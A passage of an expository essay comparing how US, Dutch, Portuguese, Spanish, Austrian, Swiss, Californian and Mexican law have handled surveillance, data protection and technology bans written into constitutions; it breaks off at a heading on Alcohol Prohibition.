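The neutral text's scope is also uncertain. It protects the content of messages, while most traffic data, such as who contacted whom and when, falls under the constitution's general privacy clause, which doesn't require a court order. The Tweede Kamer's *Onschendbaarheid brief-, telefoon- en telegraafgeheim* records that members asked whether this distinction still made sense when analysts can learn so much from traffic data alone. The interior minister kept the distinction because Article 13 would otherwise become very broad. An email's subject line counts as content if it gives some insight into the message, and judges will have to settle doubtful cases.

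### From *Olmstead* to *Katz*

Roy Olmstead ran a bootlegging business in Seattle during Prohibition. Federal agents tapped his phone lines from outside his property, without a warrant. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the US Supreme Court ruled by 5 votes to 4 that this was not a search. Chief Justice Taft reasoned that the agents had not entered a house or taken any papers. He added that Congress could keep wiretap evidence out of court.

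Lawrence Lessig's *Reading the Constitution in Cyberspace* (1996) reconstructs Justice Brandeis's dissent in *Olmstead v. United States*. The Fourth Amendment originally protected people against trespass because, when it was written, trespass was the only effective way for the state to invade their privacy. By 1928, people conducted much of their lives over telephone and telegraph wires. Brandeis argued that judges should preserve the protection people had once had, even if that meant extending the amendment beyond trespass.

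Six years later, Congress passed the Communications Act of 1934, which barred anyone from intercepting a communication and divulging it without the sender's consent. In 1937 the Supreme Court held that this applied to federal agents. But the Justice Department interpreted the act as banning only interception and disclosure together, so agents went on tapping phones and kept what they heard inside the government. The act also did not cover hidden microphones, which could pick up a conversation without touching a wire.

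In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents had attached a microphone to the outside of a phone booth that Charles Katz used to place bets. The Supreme Court ruled 7 to 1 that this was a search, and abandoned the reasoning of *Olmstead*. Justice Stewart wrote that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places". Courts still use the test from Justice Harlan's concurrence, which is whether a person expected privacy and whether society accepts that expectation as reasonable.

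Justice Black dissented. He pointed out that the framers knew about eavesdropping and could have banned it, and he thought judges had no authority to rewrite the amendment to suit the times.

Congress passed a detailed wiretap statute the following year. It required a judge's order for phone taps and hidden microphones, allowed them only for listed crimes and limited each order to 30 days, with extensions possible. Investigators also had to explain why ordinary methods would not work. A court could hardly have written all this into one judgment. But the statute covered only communications that carried a human voice. Congress extended it to computer messages in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, the act with the 180-day rule on stored email.

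### Location records in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*

In the 1970s the Supreme Court limited *Katz* by holding that people lose their expectation of privacy in information they give to a third party, such as a bank or a phone company. If courts applied this third-party doctrine strictly, it would leave most online activity unprotected, because a company nearly always holds the data.

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) created an exception. Investigators had obtained 127 days of phone location records for Timothy Carpenter, a robbery suspect, using an order under the 1986 act that required less evidence than a warrant. The Court ruled 5 to 4 that obtaining the records was a search and that the police generally needed a warrant. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that people carry their phones almost everywhere, so the records reveal nearly all their movements. The police could also trace anyone's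 past movements, including those of people nobody had suspected when the phone company made the records.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended this to a much shorter period. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify phones that were in a given area at a given time. Google first supplied anonymous data on phones within 150 metres of the building. The police narrowed the list in stages, and Google then gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's, and a record of about two hours of his movements.

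The government argued that two hours of location data was too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Google's location service. The Court rejected both arguments on 29 June 2026. The service recorded a phone's position to within about 20 metres, an average of about 720 times a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*. The Court did not consider the choice truly voluntary, because Google prompted users repeatedly and often warned that their devices would not "work correctly" without the service.

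The vote was 6 to 3, but Justice Gorsuch agreed only with the result. He rejected the *Katz* test as too vague and argued that the records were Chatrie's own "papers and effects", even though Google held them. According to NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the ruling will probably not help Chatrie, because courts usually admit evidence that police obtained in good faith under a warrant. Google had stopped keeping location histories on its servers by the time the Court ruled, but the decision still matters for the many other apps that collect location data. The Court did not say whether a geofence warrant can ever be valid.

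### Tribe's proposed amendment

In *The Constitution in Cyberspace*, the Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe (1991) suggested a constitutional amendment covering freedom of speech, press, petition and assembly, the ban on unreasonable searches, and the guarantee of due process. It would have required courts to treat these protections "as fully applicable without regard to the technological method or medium" by which people create, store, alter, send or control information (full text preserved by Elon University). Tribe also wanted judges to apply this principle when interpreting the existing text, and offered the amendment for "at least serious debate". Congress never proposed it to the states.

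The amendment would have made the result in *Olmstead* very hard to defend, since tapping a phone line and opening a sealed letter would have had to meet the same standard. It would have helped less in *Carpenter* or *Chatrie*. The third-party doctrine began with bank records and would apply equally to paper ones, so a judge could treat paper and electronic records alike and still hold that Chatrie had given up his privacy by sharing his location with Google. Some states have since made a narrower change, adding electronic data to the search clauses of their constitutions.

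### Naming a technology or interpreting a general clause

Once the Dutch constitution named the telephone in 1983, it clearly covered phone calls. But only 14 years later, the government considered the constitution's list of protected means of communication outdated. A clause naming facial recognition could also become outdated if police began identifying people by their gait instead.

General wording lets judges include a new technology but does not require them to. The Fourth Amendment names no device, yet for 39 years the Supreme Court held that it did not cover wiretaps. The amendment lists persons, houses, papers and effects, which Taft took to mean physical things. Nearly a century later, Gorsuch applied "papers" and "effects" to data on a company's servers.

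The comparison is imperfect because Dutch courts had fewer occasions to interpret Article 13 broadly. With American-style judicial review, they might have read "telegraph" to include email long before 2022. The Dutch experience therefore mainly shows the risk of naming technologies in a constitution when courts have little power to extend the text to newer ones.

Updating a constitution by interpretation avoids the amendment threshold, which matters a great deal in the United States. But one judge's vote can decide the result, as it did in *Olmstead* and *Carpenter*. A later majority can also overturn a ruling, whether it extended or refused protection, as *Katz* overturned *Olmstead*. Undoing the Dutch text would take two more readings with an election in between. Black's objection has some force, since a few unelected judges can change what a constitution does without the approval of voters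 or legislators.

Interpretation can reduce protection too. The law professor Orin Kerr argued in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011) that judges try to restore an earlier balance of power when technology upsets it. Courts tend to expand the amendment's protection when a new tool strengthens the police, as wiretapping did, and to narrow it when the tool helps criminals. Cars let smugglers move evidence before police could get a warrant, and in 1925 the Supreme Court allowed warrantless searches of cars where police had probable cause.

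### Kerr and Solove on courts and legislatures

Kerr had earlier urged courts to be cautious, arguing in *The Fourth Amendment and New Technologies* (2004) that legislatures usually make better rules while a technology is still changing. Legislatures can consult experts, write detailed rules before the technology is widespread, and amend them later. Judges must wait for a case, learn about the technology mainly from the parties, and set a precedent that may outlast the facts it was based on. He also argued that statutes had in practice done more than the Fourth Amendment to protect Americans from new kinds of surveillance.

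Daniel Solove, another law professor, replied in *Fourth Amendment Codification and Professor Kerr's Misguided Call for Judicial Deference* (2005). He argued that Congress leaves gaps in its surveillance statutes and is slow to fill them. For example, the wiretap statute keeps illegally intercepted phone calls out of court but has no such rule for emails. He also argued that the statutes are so complicated that judges struggle to apply them, and that judges can learn about technology from expert witnesses, much as legislators do. A constitutional ruling sets only a minimum, so Congress can still add protections.

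The dates below show when each source of law began to protect three kinds of information.

| Information | US statute | US courts, under the Fourth Amendment | Dutch constitution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phone calls | 1934, rewritten in 1968 | 1967 | 1983 |
| Content of emails | 1986 | 2010, in one federal appeals court | 2022 |
| Phone location records | 1986, with no warrant required | 2018, extended in 2026 | General privacy clause only |

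The history of email privacy supports Kerr's account, because Congress protected email 24 years before a federal appeals court held, in *United States v. Warshak*, that police need a warrant to read it. *Chatrie* also supports his point about timing, since the ruling came seven years after the robbery. The law on location records fits Solove's account better. Congress let police obtain these records on less evidence than a warrant requires and left that standard in place until the Court intervened. The loopholes in the 1934 act also lasted more than three decades, and Congress closed them only after *Katz*.

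Kerr's argument is stronger for detailed procedures than for the basic question of whether police need a warrant. In *Chatrie*, the court answered that question for location records but left the procedure for geofence warrants open. Congress could now limit the area a warrant may cover and require a judge to approve each stage, though courts would still decide whether those rules satisfied the Fourth Amendment.

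## The computer clauses of Portugal and Spain

Portugal's 1976 constitution included rules on computing, as did Spain's in 1978. Greece added clauses on information and data in 2001. Portugal and Spain had both just emerged from decades of dictatorship, during which the political police kept files on opponents. Portugal's parliament has rewritten its detailed prohibitions three times since, while Spain's single sentence has never been amended, though judges have greatly expanded its scope.

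### Portugal's Article 35

The original Article 35, in the Assembleia Constituinte's *Constituição da República Portuguesa* (1976), let citizens see what "mechanographic records" (such as punched-card files) contained about them, learn what the information was for, and have it corrected. It banned using computers to process data on political convictions, religious faith or private life, except for statistics that identified nobody. It also forbade the state to give citizens a single national number.

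In 1973 the dictatorship had passed a law for a national register that would have given each person one such number. An official can easily combine records from the tax office, the police and the hospitals if they all use the same number. The ban is still in force, and the identity card that Portugal introduced in 2007 carries separate numbers for civil identification, tax, social security and health. The ban is probably a weaker safeguard than it was in 1976, because software can now match records by name, address and date of birth.

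On paper, Article 18 of the same constitution made such rights self-executing and gave them horizontal effect from the start.

Portugal's single-chamber parliament can amend the constitution without a referendum if two-thirds of all its members agree. It must wait five years after one revision before starting another, unless four-fifths of its members agree to start sooner. Revisions must respect citizens' rights and liberties, so parliament can rework Article 35 but could not simply abolish the right it protects.

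| Revision | Main changes to Article 35 |
| --- | --- |
| 1982 | Banned outsiders' access to files of personal data, the linking of files and the transfer of data abroad, with exceptions set by statute. Told the legislature to define "personal data" |
| 1989 | Let statutes regulate transfers abroad and databases run by private bodies. Made citizens' access to their files subject to state and judicial secrecy |
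| 1997 | Allowed the processing of sensitive data with consent, or under a statute with safeguards against discrimination. Required an independent supervisory authority and extended protection to paper files |

The ban on linking files filled a gap in the 1976 text, because officials can combine records even without a common number. Other changes loosened rules that were too strict. Taken literally, the 1976 ban on processing data about private life would have stopped a hospital from keeping patients' records on a computer, even if the patients agreed. The 1997 revision brought the article closer to the EU's 1995 data protection directive, which allowed people to consent to such uses.

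Parliament was slower to pass the statute that the 1982 text required. In 1989 the Constitutional Court declared that parliament was breaching the constitution by failing to define personal data. Parliament passed the first data protection law in 1991, 15 years after Article 35.

### The 2022 ruling on metadata

A Portuguese statute of 2008 required phone and internet companies to keep metadata, including traffic and location data, for one year, as the Supremo Tribunal de Justiça (2024) noted in a case-law digest. Prosecutors or police investigating serious crime needed a reasoned order from a judge to obtain the data, as Fidalgo explains in *Conservação de metadados*. The statute implemented an EU directive that the EU's Court of Justice annulled in 2014, but Portugal kept the statute in force for another eight years.

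The Constitutional Court had already used Article 35 against surveillance when it struck down part of a law that gave intelligence officers access to subscriber data and device locations (Tribunal Constitucional, 2019). The ombudsman then asked it to review the metadata statute, and in April 2022 the court annulled the main provisions in *Acórdão n.º 268/2022* (Tribunal Constitucional, 2022).

The court objected that companies had to keep traffic and location data on everyone, including people with no connection to any crime. The law also did not require companies to store the data inside the EU, where an independent authority could supervise it. And the authorities did not have to notify people whose data they had accessed, even once doing so could no longer harm an investigation or endanger anyone. The operative part of the ruling, which jurisprudencia.pt reproduces, relies on the right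 to see one's own data, the ban on access to other people's data, and the general right to privacy. Parliament had added the ban on access in 1982, so the court was partly applying an amendment.

The ruling had retroactive effect, which threatened cases built on metadata. The prosecutor general asked the Constitutional Court to annul it, arguing that its reasoning contradicted its conclusion, but the court refused. The Supremo Tribunal de Justiça held that final convictions would stand, because the Constitutional Court had not decided otherwise.

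Parliament's first replacement still required companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data, but for a shorter time. The Constitutional Court blocked it in December 2023, before it became law. In *Análise das decisões do Tribunal Constitucional*, Conceição credits the EU Court's 2014 ruling with changing how Portuguese judges approached the subject.

A second replacement passed in February 2024. Under the new law, as described in the Ministério Público's *Nota prática 26* (2024), a guide for prosecutors, companies can keep subscriber data on everyone, but traffic and location data only selectively. A panel of Supreme Court judges must authorise the selective retention in advance. According to the guide, prosecutors can still obtain the records that companies keep for billing under a 2004 law. But in April 2025 the Tribunal da Relação de Lisboa (2025), an appeal court, applied the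 stricter rule to itemised billing as well as location data. How much access the police have lost therefore depends on which reading prevails.

### The 2021 digital charter

In May 2021 Portugal also adopted a Charter of Human Rights in the Digital Era, which is an ordinary law despite its name. Under Article 9, the use of AI must respect fundamental rights and balance explainability, security, transparency and responsibility. If an algorithm makes a decision with a significant impact on someone, that person must be told and be able to appeal, and the decision must be auditable. The article leaves the details of these rights to other statutes.

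Article 6 of the charter promised protection against disinformation. It defined the term, let people complain to the media regulator, and told the state to support fact-checking bodies and the award of "quality seals". Critics feared this would lead to official judgments about what was true, and the president asked the Constitutional Court to review the article. In August 2022, about 15 months after the charter was published, parliament repealed most of the article, leaving little more than a duty to follow the EU's plan against disinformation.

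If Article 6 had been in the constitution, parliament would have needed a two-thirds majority to repeal it, and possibly a four-fifths majority to begin the process. But the charter's AI rights can be repealed as easily as Article 6 was.

### Spain's Article 18.4

Article 18.4 of the Spanish constitution says that "the law shall limit the use of computing" to guarantee citizens' honour, their personal and family privacy and the full exercise of their rights. It reads as an enabling clause. Some senators doubted it was needed, because Article 18 already protected honour and privacy. Others replied that those rights gave too little protection against computers.

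The clause is among the hardest parts of the constitution to change. Two-thirds of each house must approve the change in principle, and parliament is then dissolved. The new parliament must confirm the decision and approve the text, again by two-thirds in each house, and voters must ratify it in a referendum. Changing most of the constitution requires only three-fifths of each house. Spain has never used the harder procedure.

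Parliament did not pass the statute that Article 18.4 called for until October 1992. By then, Francisco Javier Olaverri had been trying for six years to find out what data the state held on him. In 1986 he asked the civil governor of Guipúzcoa, in the Basque Country, whether the state had computer files containing his data, what they were for, who controlled them and what they said about him. Neither the governor nor the interior minister replied. Two courts rejected his claim because he relied on a 1981 Council of Europe data protection convention that Spain had ratified but not yet implemented by statute.

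Spain's Constitutional Court (Tribunal Constitucional) ruled for him in *STC 254/1993, de 20 de julio de 1993* (1993). The government argued that a right to receive information could not exist until a statute set up the necessary procedures. The court answered that fundamental rights bind the authorities at once, so Article 18.4 must have some minimum content even without a statute. It used the 1981 convention to define that content, since the Spanish constitution requires judges to interpret rights in line with human rights treaties. People cannot object to the misuse of their data if they don't know that a file exists, so the minimum content included a right to find out whether one does.

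The court's president dissented. He accepted that a citizen might refuse to give the state certain data, but thought that only parliament could require the state to hand information over. He thought the majority was using the convention as a substitute for the missing law. The objection is reasonable, because the sentence in the constitution doesn't mention access to files. But on his reading, parliament could have denied people this access for as long as it passed no law.

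### A separate right to data protection

In judgment 292/2000, Spain's Tribunal Constitucional distinguished data protection from privacy. Privacy lets people keep others out of their personal lives, while data protection gives them control over any information that identifies them. This includes public information, because someone could use it to build a profile of their ideology, race, sexuality or finances. Others normally need a person's consent to collect or use their data, and the person can find out who holds it, correct it or have it deleted.

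The case concerned a 1999 data protection statute that let public bodies share data for new purposes if a mere regulation allowed it, and withhold information from citizens if disclosure would seriously hinder "control and verification". The court annulled these phrases, as the Comunidad de Madrid's *Comentarios a la Sentencia del Tribunal Constitucional 292/2000* sets out. Almost anything an official does could count as verification, so the statute in effect let officials set the limits of the right.

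Article 18.4 came to bind private companies too. In 1998 the court ruled against a company that had used records of union membership to deduct pay from workers over a strike. In 1999 it ruled against a bank that kept a computer file of employees' medical diagnoses without their consent.

### Political profiling and judgment 76/2019

In 2018, while Spain's parliament was replacing the country's data protection law to fit the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Socialist group proposed amendment 331, on data in elections (case note *El Tribunal Constitucional frustra la creación de "España Analytica"*, 2019). The amendment's stated aim was to prevent a repeat of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy used the data of about 50 million Facebook users for political marketing. It would have banned election advertising based on profiles unless the recipients learned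 who was targeting them and by what criteria, but parliament dropped that part.

The final text, Article 58 bis of the electoral law, let parties collect personal data on people's political opinions "in the framework of their electoral activities". The public interest covered this collection only if the parties offered "adequate safeguards", which the article did not specify. Another paragraph let parties take personal data from websites and other public sources during election periods.

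The ombudsman challenged the paragraph on political opinions on 5 March 2019, arguing that parties could combine data from many sources to reveal a person's ideology and use AI to steer voters without their noticing. Two days later the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos, the data protection agency, tried to supply the missing safeguards in its *Circular 1/2019, de 7 de marzo* (2019), which barred parties from using AI to infer people's opinions from other data.

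The government's lawyer defended the paragraph as a limit on something parties had done without any rules. He argued that the safeguards were already in the GDPR and the new data protection law, and that the agency had only spelled them out.

On 22 May the court annulled the paragraph unanimously. The Tribunal Constitucional's *STC 76/2019, de 22 de mayo de 2019* (2019) started from the rule that only a statute can restrict a fundamental right, and that the statute must itself set the purpose, the conditions and the safeguards. The paragraph failed on all three:

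- **Purpose.** It mentioned only the "public interest". The government's lawyer said that collecting opinions helped democracy to function, but the court found this too vague to test whether the restriction was proportionate.
- **Conditions.** The only limit was the reference to electoral activities, which parties can carry on outside campaigns. Nothing said which sources they could use or what they could do with the data.
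- **Safeguards.** A statute can refer to safeguards in another law, but it must do so expressly and precisely. The GDPR has 99 articles and the Spanish law 97, and none of them set out safeguards for data on political opinions. Nor could the agency fill the gap, because the constitution gives that task to parliament.

The court did not require proof that any party had misused data. The missing purpose and safeguards were themselves a serious interference with the right. It also said that no one can fix the right level of safeguards permanently, because safeguards must be updated when technology changes.

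The court used a sentence from 1978 to stop a modern form of profiling within six months of its authorisation, although the paragraph authorising it was in force during the general election of April 2019. The court did not hold that political profiling is always unconstitutional, and a statute with a clear purpose and detailed safeguards might survive. It left undecided whether the paragraph also violated freedom of ideology or the right to political participation. The paragraph on websites stayed in force because the ombudsman had not challenged it.

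### Why the clauses lasted

Portugal kept Article 35 usable mainly by amending it. Its rules were specific enough to go out of date, but parliament could revise them without a referendum and often had other reasons to amend the constitution. The 1976 text committed the country to a "society without classes", and once most parties had abandoned that goal, they revised the constitution extensively and could update Article 35 at the same time. An AI clause that needed its own amendment campaign might stay outdated for much longer.

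Parliament has not substantially changed Article 35 since 1997, and judges have done more to adapt it. Chega, a right-wing populist party, says it has agreed with the governing PSD to begin another constitutional revision in January 2027, according to Jornal Económico's *Chega faz aditamento ao seu projeto de revisão constitucional* (2026). The PSD might be able to pass some changes over the Socialists' objections with support from Chega and the Liberal Initiative, according to Carrapatoso's *O caminho (imprevisível) para a revisão constitucional* (2026).

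Spain's one-sentence clause contained few details that could go out of date. Judges took the details they needed first from the 1981 convention and later from EU law. This suited a clause that was almost impossible to amend, but it depended on judges being willing to read a duty to legislate as a right. Judges can also read the clause more narrowly. In 2022, the Constitutional Court let an employer use camera footage to justify a dismissal, although the employer had put up only a general sign about the cameras (BOE, 2022).

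EU law would now protect much of this data even without either clause. But the GDPR leaves member states some freedom over sensitive data, and Spain's parliament used that freedom to pass Article 58 bis. The constitution therefore mattered most where EU law left the choice to national legislators.

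## Technology bans and guarantees written into constitutions

The Spanish clause left later lawmakers and judges to decide how to protect people from computers. Austria, Switzerland, California and Mexico have gone further and written decisions about particular technologies into their constitutions. A proposed ban on large data centers would do the same in Ohio.

| Constitution | Policy | Adopted | What it takes to change the text |
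| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austria | No nuclear power stations | 1999 | Two-thirds of votes in the lower house |
| Switzerland | No genetically modified crops or livestock for five years | 2005 | A majority of voters nationally, and in most cantons |
| California | A right to conduct stem cell research | 2004 | A simple majority of votes cast |
| Mexico | Bans on vaping products and on planting genetically modified maize | 2025 | Two-thirds of each house of Congress and a majority of state legislatures |

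### Austria's ban on nuclear power

In 1972 Austria began building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. Large protests followed, and the government asked voters to approve a law that would let the plant start up. On 5 November 1978 they rejected it by 50.5% to 49.5%, or about 30,000 votes, and the finished plant never operated. Parliament banned nuclear power by statute the following month, and attempts to reverse the ban faded after the Chernobyl accident in 1986.

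The statute had lasted more than 20 years when parliament decided to entrench it. A committee proposed this unanimously in July 1999. According to its report, the Austrian National Council's *Bericht und Antrag des Verfassungsausschusses* (1999), the policy had broad public support, and the committee wanted later parliaments to need an equally broad majority to abandon it. The committee mentioned no current threat to the statute, but it did find a gap in the law on nuclear weapons. The new constitutional law closes this gap by obliging Austria to keep other countries' nuclear weapons off its territory, which the treaty against their spread did not do.

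Austria's ban on nuclear power began with a tiny majority in 1978, and removing it now takes two-thirds of parliament. That requirement would have been hard to justify in 1978. By 1999, however, Austrians had lived with the ban for two decades, and committee members from every party in parliament supported entrenching it.

Austria's *Bundesverfassungsgesetz für ein atomfreies Österreich* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 1999) forbids building plants that generate energy by nuclear fission or starting up existing ones. Because the ban depends on a plant's purpose, a small research reactor in Vienna can keep running. A fusion plant would also be legal, since fusion joins atoms instead of splitting them. But the ban covers every fission power plant, even one much safer than the Zwentendorf design. People who opposed nuclear power in 1978 because of the accident risk might accept some newer reactors, but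 those who objected to the waste might not.

An undated petition, *Volksbegehren „Energieangebot erweitern“*, asks parliament to narrow the ban to the fission of uranium and its products, and to allow the development and use of new nuclear technologies. This wording could also cause problems, because thorium reactors, a commonly proposed alternative, turn thorium into uranium and then split the uranium. They might therefore fall under both the ban and the permission.

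### Switzerland's moratorium on genetically modified crops

The Swiss Gene Technology Act took effect at the start of 2004 and let farmers plant genetically modified (GM) crops that had passed a safety review. While debating the act, parliament rejected several proposals for a moratorium (Menzi 2010, *Denkpause bei Gentechprodukten*). Farmers, environmentalists and consumer groups then launched a popular initiative for a five-year pause. Swiss citizens can force a vote on a change to the federal constitution by collecting 100,000 signatures, but they cannot force a vote on a change to a federal statute this way. The campaigners therefore had to seek a constitutional amendment, even though the pause was temporary.

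The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, opposed the initiative in the official voter booklet, *Volksabstimmung vom 27. November 2005* (2005). It argued that governments should assess the risks of new technologies before banning them, and that the act already did this. Nobody had applied to grow a GM crop, and the safety review would take about as long as the moratorium, so the ban would change almost nothing on farms. The lower house split 92 to 92 and rejected the initiative on its president's casting vote.

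Swiss voters approved the initiative on 27 November 2005, with 55.7% in favour and a majority in every canton. In a survey that Menzi cites, 68% mistakenly thought they were voting on a general ban on GM products, but the initiative did not restrict imports of GM food or animal feed.

The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Bundesbeschluss über die Volksinitiative «für Lebensmittel aus gentechnikfreier Landwirtschaft»* (2006) contains the clause, which kept Swiss agriculture free of gene technology "for the duration of five years" after the vote. The clause expired in November 2010. By then parliament had put the same ban into the Gene Technology Act, and it has kept renewing the ban since. The table draws on the Swiss Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture*, which proposed the first extension in 2009; *Legal bases and requirements*, a timeline from the federal environment office (FOEN); and later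 official reports.

| Ban runs until | Legal basis | Main reason given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2010 | Constitution | To settle open questions about GM farming |
| November 2013 | Statute | To let a national research programme finish |
| End of 2017 | Statute | Renewed alongside the farm policy for 2014 to 2017 |
| End of 2021 | Statute | To work out how GM and other farming could coexist |
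| End of 2025 | Statute | No political consensus on lifting the ban |
| End of 2030 | Statute | To finish a law on gene-edited plants |

The research programme reported in 2012 that it had found no particular risk to health or the environment from GM plants, but parliament still extended the ban. For the latest extension, a parliamentary committee proposed two years and the government wanted five. The lower house backed five years by 153 votes to 42, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. The upper house approved the extension in June 2025 with no votes against and two abstentions, Swissinfo reported.

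### The debate over gene editing

When Swiss voters approved the moratorium, genetic modification usually meant inserting a gene from another species. Breeders can now use tools such as CRISPR, which cuts DNA at a chosen point, to make small changes without adding foreign genes. *Regulation of New Genomic Techniques*, from naturalsciences.ch, explains that some of the resulting plants are indistinguishable from conventionally bred ones. Conventional breeders may use radiation or chemicals to cause mutations, and their crops need no safety authorisation.

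The Gene Technology Act defines a GM organism as one whose genetic material has been changed in a way that does not happen naturally through crossing or recombination. In 2023 the Federal Council concluded, after considering two outside legal opinions, that this definition covers all gene-edited organisms. The ban therefore applies to them, although its text has hardly changed since 2005.

Parliament had already asked the government to draft a separate approval procedure for plants from new breeding technologies by mid-2024. The Swiss National Council's *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (2024) describes two delays. The government first wanted to study the European Commission's proposals, because Switzerland trades heavily with the EU, and then decided to write a new act instead of amending the old one. The government published a draft in March 2025, which FOEN's *Bundesgesetz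 über Pflanzen aus neuen Züchtungstechnologien* (2025) presents as the risk-based procedure that parliament had requested.

The EU finished first, adopting its regulation in June 2026. The regulation exempts edited plants that are equivalent to conventional ones from environmental risk assessment, which the Swiss draft would require for every edited plant. The industry association scienceindustries, in *New breeding methods* (2026), says the Swiss draft would make the techniques unusable in practice. Its members have a commercial interest, but some academics share part of the concern. Bruno Studer, a plant scientist, argues in ETH Zurich's *Bruno Studer, when will we see drought-tolerant CRISPR crops in Swiss fields?* (2026) that diverging from the EU would add red tape and make it harder to exchange plant material.

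Opponents of gene technology tried to amend the Swiss constitution with another initiative. Swissinfo's *Legal complaint after Swiss food safety initiative fails* reports that it failed because only about 96,200 signatures were valid. The campaigners say thousands more went missing and have filed a criminal complaint.

### How the Swiss sunset clause limits the cost of error

A sunset clause limits how long a mistaken rule can last without a new decision. Suppose a mistaken ban costs farmers 10 million francs a year. If the ban is permanent and a repeal campaign has a 5% chance of succeeding each year, it will last another 20 years on average and cost 200 million francs. With a five-year sunset clause, it can cost at most 50 million francs before it needs another vote.

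The clause also changes who has to act. Opponents of a permanent constitutional ban must win a referendum to end it, while a temporary ban expires unless its supporters can get a majority to continue it.

When Switzerland's 2005 clause expired, the decision also moved from the constitution to ordinary legislation. Parliament can now allow gene-edited crops by passing an act, which goes to a referendum only if opponents collect 50,000 signatures. If the clause had been permanent, the same change would probably have needed approval from both voters and most cantons.

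But the protection against error is weaker than it looks, because parliament has renewed the ban five times and by 2030 it will have lasted 25 years. Most of the renewals were meant to allow time for research or a new law, and a legislature that can keep extending the deadline has less reason to finish. Still, the ban seems to have done little harm so far. The 2024 committee report found no discernible effect on the Swiss economy. Laboratory work and field trials have continued, and the country has authorised one GM soya and three GM maize strains for food or feed, according to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, from the federal biosafety committee (SECB). The ban could do more harm if gene-edited crops turn out to be much better than conventional ones.

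A sunset clause can also let a good rule lapse because a legislature is deadlocked, and companies that dislike the rule may wait for it to expire. Sunset clauses suit a pause on an uncertain technology better than a promise that people must be able to rely on for decades, such as one about the use of their medical records.

### California's right to stem cell research

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create new lines with private or state money. California passed a statute in 2002 that expressly permitted such research, but it provided little funding, and a later legislature could have repealed it.

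Robert Klein, a property developer whose son had diabetes, led a campaign with patient groups for California's Proposition 71. Voters approved it in November 2004 by 59% to 41%, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 71 (2004)*. The measure created a state research institute, authorised $3 billion in bonds to fund it and added a "right to conduct stem cell research" to the state constitution. The right gave scientists some assurance that California would not ban their work after they had moved there and built laboratories.

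But it protected them only from the state and its local governments. The US House of Representatives voted in 2001 and 2003 to make it a crime to create cloned human embryos, even for research. If the Senate had agreed, the federal ban would have overridden the part of California's clause that covers stem cells from cloned embryos.

On *CGS's campaign website opposing Proposition 71*, the Center for Genetics and Society supported properly regulated embryonic stem cell research but objected to the constitutional changes. It argued that the changes gave interested parties control over a large sum of public money and shielded those parties from public accountability. Klein went on to chair the institute's governing board. Opponents also sued, and the state could not sell its research bonds normally until the litigation ended in 2007.

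In 2006 and 2007, researchers found ways to turn ordinary adult cells, such as skin cells, into pluripotent stem cells, which can develop into many types of tissue. The California Constitution's *Article XXXV* (2004) probably protects this method, although it mentions only two sources of pluripotent cells, cloning and embryos left over from fertility treatment. It defines the cells by what they can do, and says that they "may be derived" from those sources, not that they must be. A clause protecting only "embryonic stem cells" would not have covered the new method.

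President Barack Obama lifted the federal funding restriction in March 2009, less than five years after the vote. The constitutional right remains, though the original reason for it has mostly gone. Keeping it costs the state little, because it allows research without requiring the state to fund any. The bond money ran out. *California Voters to Decide Future of Stem Cell Funding Agency* (Zimmer, 2020) reported on a plan to raise another $5.5 billion, which voters narrowly approved. The State of California's *Proposition 14* (2020) authorized the new bonds by changing the Health and Safety Code, without amending the constitution again.

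### Mexico's vaping and maize amendments

Mexico's government had already tried to ban vaping products by statute and decree. Regulators treated a clause in the tobacco control statute as a ban, but in 2021 the Supreme Court held that a total ban under that clause violated equality and the freedom to trade, since ordinary cigarettes remained legal. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador banned sales by decree in 2022, and companies won court rulings against the decree too. In February 2024 he proposed putting the ban in the constitution.

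Congress passed the amendment under his successor, Claudia Sheinbaum, and it took effect in January 2025. It requires legislation to punish activities involving electronic cigarettes, vaporisers and similar devices specified by law. Courts could no longer reject a ban merely because it conflicted with the constitutional freedom to trade, and a separate amendment of October 2024 had stopped them from reviewing constitutional amendments. The aim was thus mainly to stop courts from overturning a ban, whereas Austria's parliament was trying to restrain later parliaments.

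The vaping provision still needed a statute to set the penalties. Congress had 180 days to pass one but took about a year. Since January 2026, people who make or sell vaping products have faced up to eight years in prison, though using them is not a crime. The provision's open-ended reference to similar devices lets Congress extend the ban to new products without another amendment. A future government could also soften the penalties, but it would probably have to amend the constitution to allow a regulated market. That could matter for public health, because a Cochrane review of clinical trials has found that nicotine e-cigarettes help more smokers quit than patches or gum do.

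The maize amendment followed a trade dispute. In 2023 López Obrador banned GM maize in tortillas and dough and ordered officials to phase it out of other food and animal feed. The United States, which exports large amounts of GM maize to Mexico, challenged the measures under the North American trade agreement and won in December 2024. The ruling did not concern planting, which a court order had blocked since 2013 while a lawsuit continued. Sheinbaum's government wanted a permanent planting ban that did not depend on that lawsuit. The lower house approved the amendment by 409 votes to 69 and the Senate by 97 to 16, and it took effect in March 2025.

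Supporters wanted to protect Mexico's many native varieties, which can cross with GM maize growing nearby. The amendment calls maize part of the national identity and requires farmers to grow it without genetic modifications that overcome natural barriers to reproduction or recombination, "such as" transgenic ones. It allows other uses of GM maize that pass an official assessment, so imports can continue.

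This wording leaves it unclear whether farmers may plant gene-edited maize. A breeder could argue that a small edit that might have arisen naturally does not overcome a natural barrier. An opponent could reply that the technique itself is unnatural, and the Swiss government read a similar definition broadly. Mexico has passed more than 250 decrees amending its constitution since 1917, so the text may be easier to correct than the formal threshold for amendment suggests. But an amendment still needs a two-thirds majority, which Sheinbaum's coalition has and a later government might not.

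### Alcohol Prohibition

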